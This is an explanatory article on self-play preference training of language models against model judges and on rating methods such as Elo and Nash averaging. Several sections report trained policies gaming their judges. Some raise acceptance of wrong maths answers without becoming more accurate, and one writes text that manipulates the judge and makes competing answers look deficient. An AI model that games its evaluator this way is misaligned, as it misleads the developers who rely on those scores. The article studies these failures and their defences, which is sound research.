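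Between GPT-4o and Llama, however, leakage was close to zero. This means either that neither judge favoured its own student, or that the two have similar preferences and favoured the same student. The score can't distinguish these cases because it measures only how far the two judges disagree.

Leakage was also much weaker, at 5.2%, when the judges only chose between the student's own answers and the student trained on those choices with DPO. This setup is closer to most self-play training. Tsai and colleagues' main DNO runs fall in between, since they used a DPO loss but included answers by GPT-4o, which also judged the final test. Most of the gain remained when other models replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, so that part did not depend on training with the test judge. The rest could come from leakage or from GPT-4o being a better annotator.

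### Confident verdicts between near-identical answers

In self-play, both answers come from the same model and often mean nearly the same thing. A good judge should give each a win probability near 0.5, but PairRM often gives one an extreme win probability, even when a text-similarity model scores the pair above 0.9 out of 1. SPPO treats these probabilities as exact targets, so it pushes the policy strongly towards one of two nearly equivalent answers.

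*S-SPPO*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, pulls such verdicts towards 50%. If $S$ is the similarity between two answers, from 0 to 1, the calibrated preference is

$$P_c(y \succ y') = \tfrac12 + (1-S)\big[P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12\big]$$

A 95% verdict on a pair with similarity 0.9 becomes 54.5%, while a verdict on two unrelated answers stays the same. Since $S$ does not depend on the order of the answers, the two players' win rates still sum to one, and the calibrated game has a Nash policy. A second component pushes apart the model's internal representations of the winning and losing answers to keep them from collapsing into one.

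The improvement over SPPO is real but modest. The table shows Llama-3-8B after three rounds, judged by GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| SPPO | 44.79% |
| With calibrated ties only | 46.16% |
| With separated representations only | 45.20% |
| S-SPPO, with both | 47.46% |

S-SPPO led by 5.4 points without length control and 2.7 points with it, so about half of its raw lead disappears once the regression adjusts for its longer answers. On Mistral 7B, the length-controlled lead was 1.2 points.

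The evidence that overconfident verdicts made SPPO deteriorate is weaker. SPPO's AlpacaEval score rose in every round. On Llama, its MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.93 out of 10 and its Arena-Hard score from 31.0% to 29.8%, which *S-SPPO* calls a severe collapse. Arena-Hard has only 500 questions, so a drop of 1.2 points could easily be noise. S-SPPO improved on both tests over the same rounds, but model judges also score both tests, so the results don't show whether people would notice the difference.

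### Training runs that fooled their judge

Mathematics is a cleaner test because a program can check the answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve school mathematics problems and accept or reject its own solutions without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the accepted solutions. After two rounds, averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In runs of five rounds, acceptance rose to around 90% and stayed there, much as we would expect from the length example.

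The accepted wrong answers became shorter on average, so a correction for length would not have caught the problem. Rewarding correct answers instead of accepted ones removed the inflation, which suggests that the judge, not DPO, caused it.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, because the gap between acceptance and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step, the gap was only 9–13 points. The outcome also varied between runs, and two of the five runs with another model, Gemma 3, showed no inflation.

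Stronger judges help, though not reliably. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on similar problems with a separate, fixed judge, and without a penalty for drift. The table shows results for a model with half a billion parameters after 150 steps, on problems kept out of training:

| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
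| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The larger Qwen judges were harder to fool, but judges of similar size differed widely. Late in training, the 7-billion Qwen judge accepted 47% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% for an 8-billion Llama judge and 89% for a 7-billion OLMo judge. (The flat accuracy under the largest Qwen judge may not be that judge's fault, because the small model did not clearly improve even when Wang rewarded correct answers directly.)

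Neither experiment used pairwise preferences on open-ended prompts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, then trained policies with the small judges and scored the results with the stronger model. When the small judges gave a verdict straight away, the policies eventually got close to the maximum score from their own judge while their score from the stronger model fell, and using larger judges only delayed this decline.

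When the judges reasoned before deciding, scores from the stronger model also rose. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to write text that manipulated the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a newer Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of much stronger models.

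A policy trained with a pairwise judge did even better, at 90.8%, partly by making the competing answer look deficient. That trick depends on the opposing answer, as the quirk in the three-length example does. But the experiment compared the policy only with fixed baselines, so we can't tell from it whether the trick leads to cycles.

### How well do the defences work?

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits how far a model can exploit the judge, but it restrains real improvements just as much. In the length example, with an even split as the reference, the long answer's log-odds at the penalised equilibrium are $0.15/\tau$, which gives it a probability of 82% at $\tau = 0.1$ and 54% at $\tau = 1$. A more accurate answer that also won 65% of the time would get the same probabilities. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with the judges that did not reason, and it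 did not prevent the exploitation.

Calibrated ties are more selective. If the long answer is a padded copy of the short one, with a similarity of 0.9, its 65% win rate becomes 51.5%. Without a penalty, the long answer still eventually takes over, because calibration shrinks its advantage without reversing it. But with a penalty of $\tau = 0.1$, its equilibrium probability drops from 82% to 54%, while a better answer with a different meaning would keep most of its advantage. Calibration and the penalty therefore work better together. They would not stop a policy like the one in the last experiment, whose manipulative text differs greatly from an honest answer. A similarity model can also rate two answers as similar when a single "not" reverses the meaning, and calibration then weakens a useful signal.

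A second judge from another model family is a reasonable check. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used one to check a research agent's use of sources. The second judge agreed with a human at least as often as the original judge did, and the original was more lenient where the two judges differed. The comparison covered only 48 pairs and one human annotator.

Under heavier optimisation pressure, the second judge can miss the same errors as the first. After Zhou's self-play runs, the model's own judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%. A Llama judge that had played no part in training went from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge from 76% to 92%. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree still let through 55% of wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs. The Llama judge's smaller rise would still have been a useful warning, because it showed that much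 of the apparent gain was specific to the training judge.

When the whole panel served as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge kept out of training also accepted wrong answers more often. A second judge is therefore more useful for testing than for training, since the policy can learn to satisfy any judge whose verdicts it trains on.

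In Zhou's experiments, making the judge write down its own answer before using the model's cut false acceptances to 1%, from 72% when the judge was only told to recompute the answer. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly. On programming problems, it only partly closed the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge and made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable. It has no obvious counterpart for essays or advice.

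For open-ended answers, the most direct way to check whether a model is exploiting the judge is to ask people. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of human raters preferred the trained model on 50.7% of prompts and the original on 8.7%, with ties on the rest. For a panel of model judges, the figures were 63.3% and 13.3%. The judges chose a winner more often, but people also favored the trained model, so the improvement does not seem to have been an exploit, at least as far as these non-expert raters could tell.

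*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that an expert agreed with the training judge on 62 of 80 pairs, and that agreement dropped as the model improved. It attributes the drop to later pairs differing only in subtle ways. A small bias in the judge has the most influence on such pairs, so a judge validated at the start of a run may be less trustworthy by the end.

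Human preferences can also shape the judge. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that model judges preferred model-written sections to the originals in published academic papers 63.5–84.6% of the time. Fitting the scoring criteria to a set of expert-written sections reversed the ranking on new papers. However, the test assumes that the published version is always better.

People can check a finished model without making many comparisons. In the length example, the judge's verdict implies that the trained model beats its starting version about 57% of the time, but people would be split evenly. About 200 human comparisons, spread over different prompts, would put 57% and 50% two standard errors apart.

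## How does Nash averaging rate models, and where does it fail?

A win rate compares two models, but a developer with dozens of checkpoints or competitors usually wants one number for each. Elo ratings provide that number, but they don't show circular results, and they shift when someone adds near-identical models to the pool. Nash averaging rates each model by its results against the mixture of models that is hardest to beat. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proposed it so that evaluators could put every available model and task into one table without first removing duplicates. However, a handful of results can decide the ratings, and a tiny change in one result can change a model's rating a lot.

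### Where Elo goes wrong

After each game, Elo adjusts both players' ratings by how surprising the result was. If $\hat p_{ij}$ is the predicted chance that player $i$ beats player $j$, and $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the update is

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K(S - \hat p_{ij})$$

where $K$ is usually 16 or 32. Over many games the ratings settle once every player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Very different tables can have the same totals. In rock-paper-scissors each throw wins half its points overall, so all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts 50% for every pairing even though paper always beats rock.

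Totals also depend on who is in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three are rated zero. If a clone of C joins the pool, B gains a second easy opponent and A gains a second hard one. Balduzzi and colleagues report that B's rating rises to 63 and A's falls to −63. (Solving for the ratings at which predicted and actual totals match gives about 72.) With a gap of 126 points, Elo predicts that B will beat A 67% of the time, but A wins 90% of their games.

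Clones distort Elo even without a cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these three players predict that A beats C only 78% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction drops to 63%.

Elo is exact only when the Hodge decomposition finds no cyclic part in the table. Each player's rating is then simply its average log-odds against the whole pool. Balduzzi and colleagues show what happens otherwise with results from eight Go programs, seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. Three of the programs formed a cycle, and Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings:

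| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network over AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The last column comes from an extension they call multidimensional Elo, or mElo. In its simplest version, each player has a rating $r$ and two further numbers, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the prediction is

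$$\hat p_{ij} = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + c_{i1}c_{j2} - c_{i2}c_{j1}\big)$$

The last two terms represent cycles, as in the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model described earlier, but mElo learns the numbers from each player's results instead of computing them from the text of a response. mElo was bound to fit the Go results more closely because it has sixteen extra numbers for only 28 pairings. The table therefore shows that mElo can represent the cycle, but not how well it would predict new games. mElo also doesn't solve the problem of clones, since adding copies of a player can still shift everyone's numbers.

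### Nash averaging step by step

Nash averaging first converts every win rate in the cross-play table to log-odds, written $A_{ij}$ for player $i$ against player $j$. A 50% win rate becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2, and 99% becomes 4.6. A 100% win rate would become infinite, so an evaluator has to cap it first.

Next, imagine two raters who each pick a team, meaning a set of weights over the players that add up to one. If the first rater picks weights $p$ and the second picks $q$, the first receives

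$$\sum_{i,j} p_i\,q_j\,A_{ij}$$

and the second receives the negative of that. This is the average log-odds when a random member of the first team meets a random member of the second. At equilibrium, each rater has a team that no other team beats on average. If one player beats everyone, both raters pick that player alone. In rock-paper-scissors, they pick all three equally.

Some tables have many equilibrium teams, so Nash averaging uses the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. There is always exactly one, because if two tied, an even blend of them would also be an equilibrium and would have a higher entropy than either.

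With this team's weights written $p^*$, each player's rating is its average log-odds against the team:

$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,p^*_j$$

No rating can be above zero, because a player with a positive rating would beat the team, which is unbeatable. Every player on the team scores zero, so its members always tie for first. If the table has no cyclic part, the team contains only the best player, or those tied for best, and the ratings are ordinary Elo ratings shifted so that the top one is zero. If every player's average log-odds is zero, every player is on the team with equal weight.

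The team is unbeatable in average log-odds, but it can still lose more than half its games. In the three-response game used earlier, the log-odds are 2.2 for $b$ over $a$ and for $c$ over $b$, and 1.4 for $a$ over $c$. The team is 38% $a$, 24% $b$ and 38% $c$, slightly different from the Nash policy's 36%, 27% and 36%. Always answering $a$ would beat this team 51.8% of the time. An evaluator who wants a team that no opponent beats more than 50% of the time has to build the table from win rates instead.

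### What happens when a player is copied

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the effect of clones with a more lopsided cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6. The three players start with a weight of 1/3 each and a rating of zero. After a second copy of C joins, the weights become 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for each C. A's rating is then

$$\tfrac13(4.6) - \tfrac16(4.6) - \tfrac16(4.6) = 0$$

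and the others also remain at zero. A plain average of log-odds over the four players gives −1.15 for A and +1.15 for B, so B appears to be the best player only because someone entered C twice. How the two copies of C split their combined third makes no difference to anyone's rating. The entropy rule just makes the split even.

Balduzzi and colleagues state as a theorem that adding copies of a player never changes the ratings. Their proof shows that each equilibrium team in the original table corresponds to equilibrium teams in the enlarged one, with the copied player's weight shared among its copies. This proves the theorem when the original table has only one equilibrium team, but not when the entropy rule has to choose among several. Suppose A and B draw with each other and both beat C, A with log-odds of 1 and B with log-odds of 2. Any mixture of A and B is unbeatable, and the entropy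 rule picks the most even one, half and half, which gives C a rating of −1.5. If a copy of B joins, the most even team gives a third to each of A, B and the copy, and C's rating drops to −1.67. With two weak players instead of one, a copy can reverse their order. The problem requires an exact tie at the top, which is unusual in a table based on many games, and it never affects the players who share first place.

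### Rating on tasks, and the Atari result

Nash averaging also works when the table shows agents' scores on tasks. One rater picks a mixture of agents to maximize the score, and the other picks a mixture of tasks to minimize it. An agent's rating is its average score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks.

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which one redundant task reverses a ranking. The last column below adds the Nash average, which comes from solving the game:

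| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near copy of task 3 | Average of first three | Average of all four | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 85.06 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.00 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

Adding the near copy moves C from last place to first in the plain averages but does not change the Nash averages. The equilibrium puts about 70% of the weight on task 1 and 30% on task 3. The near copy gets none because it is slightly easier than task 3 for the equilibrium mixture of agents.

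Balduzzi and colleagues then reanalysed published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, a standard test of game-playing programs at the time. The agents included human players and programs that moved at random. Several programs had beaten the human scores on average, but Nash averaging put humans in a tie for first place. They concluded that the test contained too many games that suited the programs, and that programs had not yet surpassed human performance. This was a reasonable reading of the 2018 table, although the tie means only that humans were part of the equilibrium team, not that they and the best programs were equally good. The reading is now out of date because DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the human benchmark on every game in the standard set of 57 in 2020, and an agent that does better on every game ranks above humans however the games are weighted.

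### A few tasks can decide everything

In the small example above, task 2 has no influence on the ratings, although it separates A from C by 19 points. The rater who picks tasks is trying to keep scores low, and other tasks do that better. On large tables this can discard most of the data. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* applied Nash averaging to eight Atari programs and then repeated the calculation with a human and a random player added:

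| Agents in the table | Tied for first | Games with any weight |
|---|---|---|
| Eight programs | A3C, Distributional DQN, Dueling DQN, Rainbow | Assault 36%, Boxing 29%, Breakout 26%, Venture 9% |
| The same, plus a human and a random player | A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow, human | Montezuma's Revenge 40%, Breakout 39%, Gopher 17%, Asterix 3% |

Only four of 54 games counted each time, and Breakout was the only game that counted both times. Yet one program, Rainbow, beat each of the others on a majority of the games in both tables. Scores in different games have different units, so the calculation first rescales each game's scores to run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A new agent can change those limits, so some of the instability may come from the rescaling rather than the equilibrium. Without rescaling, all the weight goes to a skiing game in which every agent scores below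 −10,000.

Nash averaging gave a similar result for language models. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks such as web shopping and operating a database, it put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and the remaining 13.5% on household tasks. Web shopping was the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first. GPT-4 therefore tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was much weaker on the other tasks.

This is the right behaviour for measuring how a model does in the worst case. But choosing a model for a known mix of work requires setting the task weights, which Nash averaging doesn't allow. Entering an important task five times has no effect, by design. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user "for good or ill". They also warn that the choice of tasks depends on the agents in the table and vice versa, so the method works best with a diverse pool of both.

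### Ratings that jump, and ratings that follow the pool

Nash averages can also jump after a very small change in the data. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three players form a cycle with equal margins, to which they add a ranking of adjustable strength $\varepsilon$. The log-odds are

$$A_{12} = 1 + \varepsilon, \qquad A_{23} = 1 + \varepsilon, \qquad A_{31} = 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

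As long as $\varepsilon$ is below ½, player 3 still beats player 1, so the cycle remains. The team's weights are $(1+\varepsilon)/3$, $(1-2\varepsilon)/3$ and $(1+\varepsilon)/3$, and everyone has a rating of zero. Above ½, player 1 beats both of the others and becomes the whole team. The ratings on either side of the change are:

| $\varepsilon$ | Player 3's win rate against player 1 | Team weights | Ratings |
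|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 50.5% | 49.7%, 0.7%, 49.7% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51 | 49.5% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |

Player 2 drops from tied for first to clearly last, mainly because of a one-point change in a game it didn't play. An evaluator would need about 40,000 games between players 1 and 3 to tell a 50.5% win rate from an even match with reasonable confidence.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove a weaker form of stability. If no entry in the table changes by more than some amount, the old team can't lose by more than that amount on average in the new table. The team from the first row is still almost unbeatable in the second. But people read the ratings rather than the team, and the theorem doesn't limit how far the ratings can move. Balduzzi and colleagues mention a smoothed version of the equilibrium that changes more gradually, but it is no longer immune to clones.

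Adding a player can have the same effect as a new result. Suppose a league's main agent beats an older agent 90% of the time, so the older agent's rating is −2.2. Then an exploiter joins that beats the main agent 60% of the time but loses to the older agent 90% of the time. The three now form a cycle, and the older agent rises to joint first without having improved. Whether that is a fault depends on what the rating is for, because the older agent is now useful as a defence against the exploiter but still usually loses to the main agent. A league full of narrow exploiters, like AlphaStar's, is likely to produce many such rises in rating.

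Nash averaging also treats the judge's verdicts as correct. If a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time, as in the length example, the model that writes long answers gets all the weight and the model that writes short ones gets a rating of −0.62. Every entry in the table has the same bias, so changing the weights can't remove it.

### Treating tasks as voters

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* proposes treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and combining the rankings with a voting rule. Scores from different tasks then don't need a common unit, and a user can give an important task extra votes. The paper favours using the maximal lottery, which is voting theorists' name for the unpenalised Nash solution, in repeated rounds. Each round finds the winning agent or mixture of agents and removes the winners before the next round. On AgentBench,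 GPT-4 won the first round outright, and each of the next five rounds also had a single winner. The seventh round produced a mixture of ChatGLM (56%) and a version of Google's Bison (43%), so the two were placed on the same level.

The authors also tested several voting rules on about 31,000 human games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players who form and break alliances. They built rankings from most of the games and used them to predict the finishing order in 3,000 others, repeating this with 50 random splits. Copeland's rule, which scores players by how many opponents they beat, predicted the order best, significantly better than Elo. Borda's rule, which awards points for each finishing position, did significantly worse than Elo.

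Voting has a cost, which Marris and colleagues point out: rankings discard the size of a difference. A task on which one model scores 51 and another 50 counts as much as one on which they score 99 and 1. (The small example above shows the effect. B beats A only on task 3 and C beats A only on task 3, so A wins outright under a majority rule, although C's lead of 23 points on that task is the largest gap in the table.)

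There is also disagreement about whether to treat a repeated task as a clone or a vote. In an election, a thousand people who share an opinion should count as a thousand votes. On a website where anyone can submit prompts, a thousand copies of one prompt may reflect what people need, or they may be someone's attempt to promote a model. Nash averaging ignores copies of both tasks and agents, while voting methods ignore copies of agents but count every copy of a task. Neither approach can distinguish real demand from manipulation, since the two may look the same in the table.

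### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works only when one rater's gain is the other's loss. Marris and colleagues extended the idea to games with any number of players and any payoffs. In their approach, a hypothetical mediator draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a known distribution. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and always making the same choice. The deviation rating of a choice is how much the player's payoff would change by doing so:

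$$r_i(a_i') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\big[G_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - G_i(a)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the mediator's distribution, $G_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $a$ is a combination of choices, and $a_{-i}$ is the other players' choices in $a$. At equilibrium, the rating is zero or negative, as in Nash averaging.

Games like this usually have many equilibria, which would give different ratings. Marris and colleagues choose the one that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fix the ratings that can't go any lower, and repeat with the rest. Because this selects among ratings instead of weights, copies have no effect. In the earlier example with A and B tied at the top, C gets a rating of −2 whether the table contains one copy of B or two. Marris and colleagues describe Nash averaging as a special case of their method, up to a constant. That holds when the equilibrium is unique but not when there are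 several, as in this example, where Nash averaging gave C −1.5.

The method was tested on LiveBench, which scores language models on 18 tasks. Two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. Each model player receives its own model's score minus the other's, and the task player receives the size of that difference, so it favours tasks that separate models over tasks that are merely hard. On data from August 2024, four models tied for first: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each did particularly well on a different task. Elo ranked the four, but any such ranking depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains.

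Marris and colleagues also used the ratings to improve a small population of randomly generated players in two simple games, repeatedly replacing the lowest-rated quarter with new players. They measured how much a player could gain by switching from the population's equilibrium to any strategy in the full game. Plain averages reduced this gain only in the zero-sum game, while deviation ratings reduced it in both.

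### Models, rivals and prompts

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025, a different team from COMAL's) used a similar three-player game in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* to study leaderboards on which people submit their own prompts. One player chooses a prompt, a "king" chooses a model, and a "rebel" chooses a model to challenge it. A judge compares the two models' answers and gives the king a payoff from −1 to 1. The prompt player receives the absolute value of the king's payoff. The rebel receives the negative of the king's payoff, except that it gets −1 if it picks the same model as the king. Without that exception, the king and the rebel could settle on the same model, and the choice of prompt would no longer matter.

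The ordinary entropy rule fails in this game, as it did in the example with tied players, because it spreads weight over copies as if they were separate options. With one copy of A and nine of B, the most even mixture gives 90% to B. Liu and colleagues replaced entropy with a measure of spread that takes similarity into account. Two options count as clones if they produce the same payoffs whatever the other players do, and a group of clones counts as one option.

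In a simulation of developers chasing ratings, each model has a level in several independent skills, and each prompt tests a mixture of those skills. Each round adds a new model, chosen as the possible improvement with the highest rating. Across 32 runs with Elo, models became narrower because Elo rewards average performance, so the quickest way to gain rating is to improve the skill that existing prompts test most often. Adding new prompts made the narrowing worse when they were selected by how well they separated the existing models, because the models already differed most in the skill that everyone was improving. With equilibrium ratings, the focus moved from one skill to another and the models remained broad.

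The simulation shows how the effect arises, but not how large it would be in practice. The simulated developers care only about the rating, and improving one skill never improves another. A real model that gets better at programming may also get better at mathematics, which would weaken the effect.

Liu and colleagues then ranked 17 real models using their answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of answers eight times. At first, the equilibrium rankings were close to Elo's, with a few models moving by one or two places. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply after 250 copies, but it still ranked first in the equilibrium rankings after 500. The guarantee applies only to exact copies, although the rankings changed only gradually when they added near copies.

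The model that kept first place was also the judge. Liu and colleagues caution that it may have favoured its own answers, and that nobody should treat the ranking as an objective assessment. The experiment shows that adding copies of prompts can't lower a model's rank, but the method would also have kept the model in first place if its favouritism as judge had put it there.

### How the methods compare, and who uses them

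Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, compared rating methods by how quickly each one recovered a known ranking. At every step, a method could request the scores of two agents on one task, and it then had to rank all the agents. The error runs from 0 to 1. In the results below, five sevenths of it reflects failure to identify the top three agents, and the rest reflects placing those three in the wrong order. The figures are averages over 10,000 steps with eight agents:

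| Method | Artificial data, tasks mostly agree | Artificial data, tasks disagree more | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Representative subset of tasks | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after every result, while the other Nash averaging figures come from a version that recalculates from all the data so far. Soft Condorcet Optimization finds the ratings that minimize a smoothed count of disagreements with the tasks' pairwise preferences. If one agent beats each of the others on a majority of tasks, the method's best solution ranks that agent first. The fourth method picks tasks that together represent the range of rankings in the full set.

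Lanctot and colleagues conclude that Elo is reliable in practice, despite its known faults. They attribute Nash averaging's poor results to the fact that it gives more weight to tasks on which agents score badly, and the rankings on those tasks may be far from the true one. Plain averaging was best on the easier artificial data but among the worst on Atari, and they take this as a warning about combining scores from different tasks.

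However, the test put Nash averaging at a disadvantage. The artificial tasks were noisy versions of a single true ranking, so there was no underlying cycle, and the researchers did not add clones. On Atari, where nobody knows the true ranking, they used as their standard the ranking that agreed best with those on all 57 games, weighted equally. A method that deliberately ignores most games was bound to do badly. The results are good evidence that Elo works when tasks broadly agree and the pool has no duplicates, but they provide little evidence about tables with large cycles. They also provide no direct evidence about Nash averaging between models, since the study tested only the version with agents and tasks.

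At least one public leaderboard seems to use an equilibrium method. Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models play games against one another, ranks models by an "Equilibrium Rating" in Werewolf, a game in which a team of villagers tries to identify hidden werewolves through conversation (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Kelly leaves the calculation to a separate technical post, so it is unclear from the announcement how closely the rating resembles Nash averaging. The platform's chess leaderboard uses Elo.

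The best-known leaderboard for chatbots, Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, calculates its scores with a regression rather than Nash averaging. According to its policy of April 2026, it reweights the votes so that showing some models more often than others does not bias the scores. This reweighting would not by itself stop a clone from shifting other models' scores, because the clone adds pairings of its own.

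## What do rising win rates and ratings show about progress?

Developers often cite each model version's wins over the previous one as evidence of progress. This is good evidence when the judge's preferences fit a single scale, because the gains then add up. Otherwise, a model can beat its predecessor in every round and end up where it started. Ratings are also limited because they summarise results only against the opponents a model has met so far, and the next opponent may expose a large weakness.

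### Beating the previous version

In the three-response game, suppose a developer trained a best response to the previous model in every round and tested it only against that model. The developer would record a win rate of 80–90% every round, but the model would cycle from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ and back to $a$, and its exploitability would never fall below 30 percentage points.

Gentler updates have the same problem. In the step worked out earlier, the new policy beat the old one 50.9% of the time but ended up further from the Nash policy.

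Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, prove that an exact step of this kind always produces a win over the previous policy. The new policy is the one that maximises its win rate against the old policy, minus $1/\eta$ times its KL divergence from that policy. Keeping the old policy would score exactly ½, with no penalty, so the maximum is at least ½. Therefore

$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \ge \frac12 + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}, \pi_t)$$

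In the example, this guarantees a win rate of at least 50.5%. The update formula also gives the exact size of the gain:

$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) - \frac12 = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}, \pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t, \pi_{t+1})\Big]$$

For a given step size, the gain depends only on how far the policy moved, not on whether it moved towards or away from the Nash policy. Every exact step that changes the policy counts as an improvement, even when the policy is cycling.

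Rosset and colleagues call this "monotonic improvement" and offer it as a practical answer to the problem that only DNO's average policy converges. It is a weak answer because it guarantees only that each policy improves on the one immediately before it. In the three-response game, a policy can improve in this sense at every step of a full loop and still end up further from the Nash policy than it started. Tsai and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only for the training judge and the training prompts, so benchmark scores may not rise.

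A second theorem in the same paper bounds how far the trained model can be from the exact step, given enough data and responses that cover the right cases. Even small errors matter because the gains are small. In the example, moving about 4% of the probability from $c$ to $a$ would cancel the gain. It would also take more than 11,000 comparisons for a win rate of 50.9% to be two standard errors above 50%.

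A developer can check whether the gains add up by testing the latest version against the first. If ten versions in a row each beat the previous one 60% of the time, Bradley-Terry scores predict that the final one will beat the starting model 98% of the time. A somewhat lower figure would not prove that the model had cycled, because win rates averaged over many prompts don't combine exactly as the scores predict. A figure near 50% would mean that most of the gains had cancelled out.

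### Do cycles disappear at the top?

The best case for optimism is in Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020). *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* suggests that the strategies in games people enjoy form a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. A few strategies at the bottom lose to everything. In the middle, many styles of play beat one another in cycles. Near the top, skill matters more than style and there is less cycling. If this is right, self-play may cycle early in training but should make steadier progress as the model improves.

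They tested the idea on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Go on a 3×3 board and StarCraft II. For most, they built about 1,000 agents per game from standard search programs, varying the search depth and random seed, and added some agents that tried to lose. The StarCraft agents came from AlphaStar's league. They then played the agents against one another and sorted them by "Nash clustering". This method finds the most evenly spread equilibrium mixture, as Nash averaging does, puts its members in the top cluster, and repeats the process with the remaining agents. A large cluster means there is a lot of cycling at that level.

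In all nine games, the clusters were largest at intermediate skill levels and smaller towards the lowest and highest. Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training with a small population, repeatedly replacing its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a certain size nearly always reached the best strategies. In an artificial game made entirely of cycles, no population was large enough to do so.

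They also proved that the middle of the top can be extremely wide. Suppose each player can send the other $n$ bits through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Then any pattern of wins and losses among $2^n$ strategies (rounded down) occurs somewhere in the game. The proof constructs these strategies so that each one encodes an identification number in its opening moves, reads the opponent's number, looks up which of the two should win, and plays accordingly. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

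These strategies lose on purpose to some opponents, so no sensible player would use them. The theorem therefore shows that long cycles exist among weak strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish the spinning-top shape. The evidence for a narrow top comes from the sampled agents, and the sampling may favour that result. Agents that use the same search method at different depths differ mainly in skill, so the sample would contain few agents that are generally weak but can exploit one weakness of a strong player.

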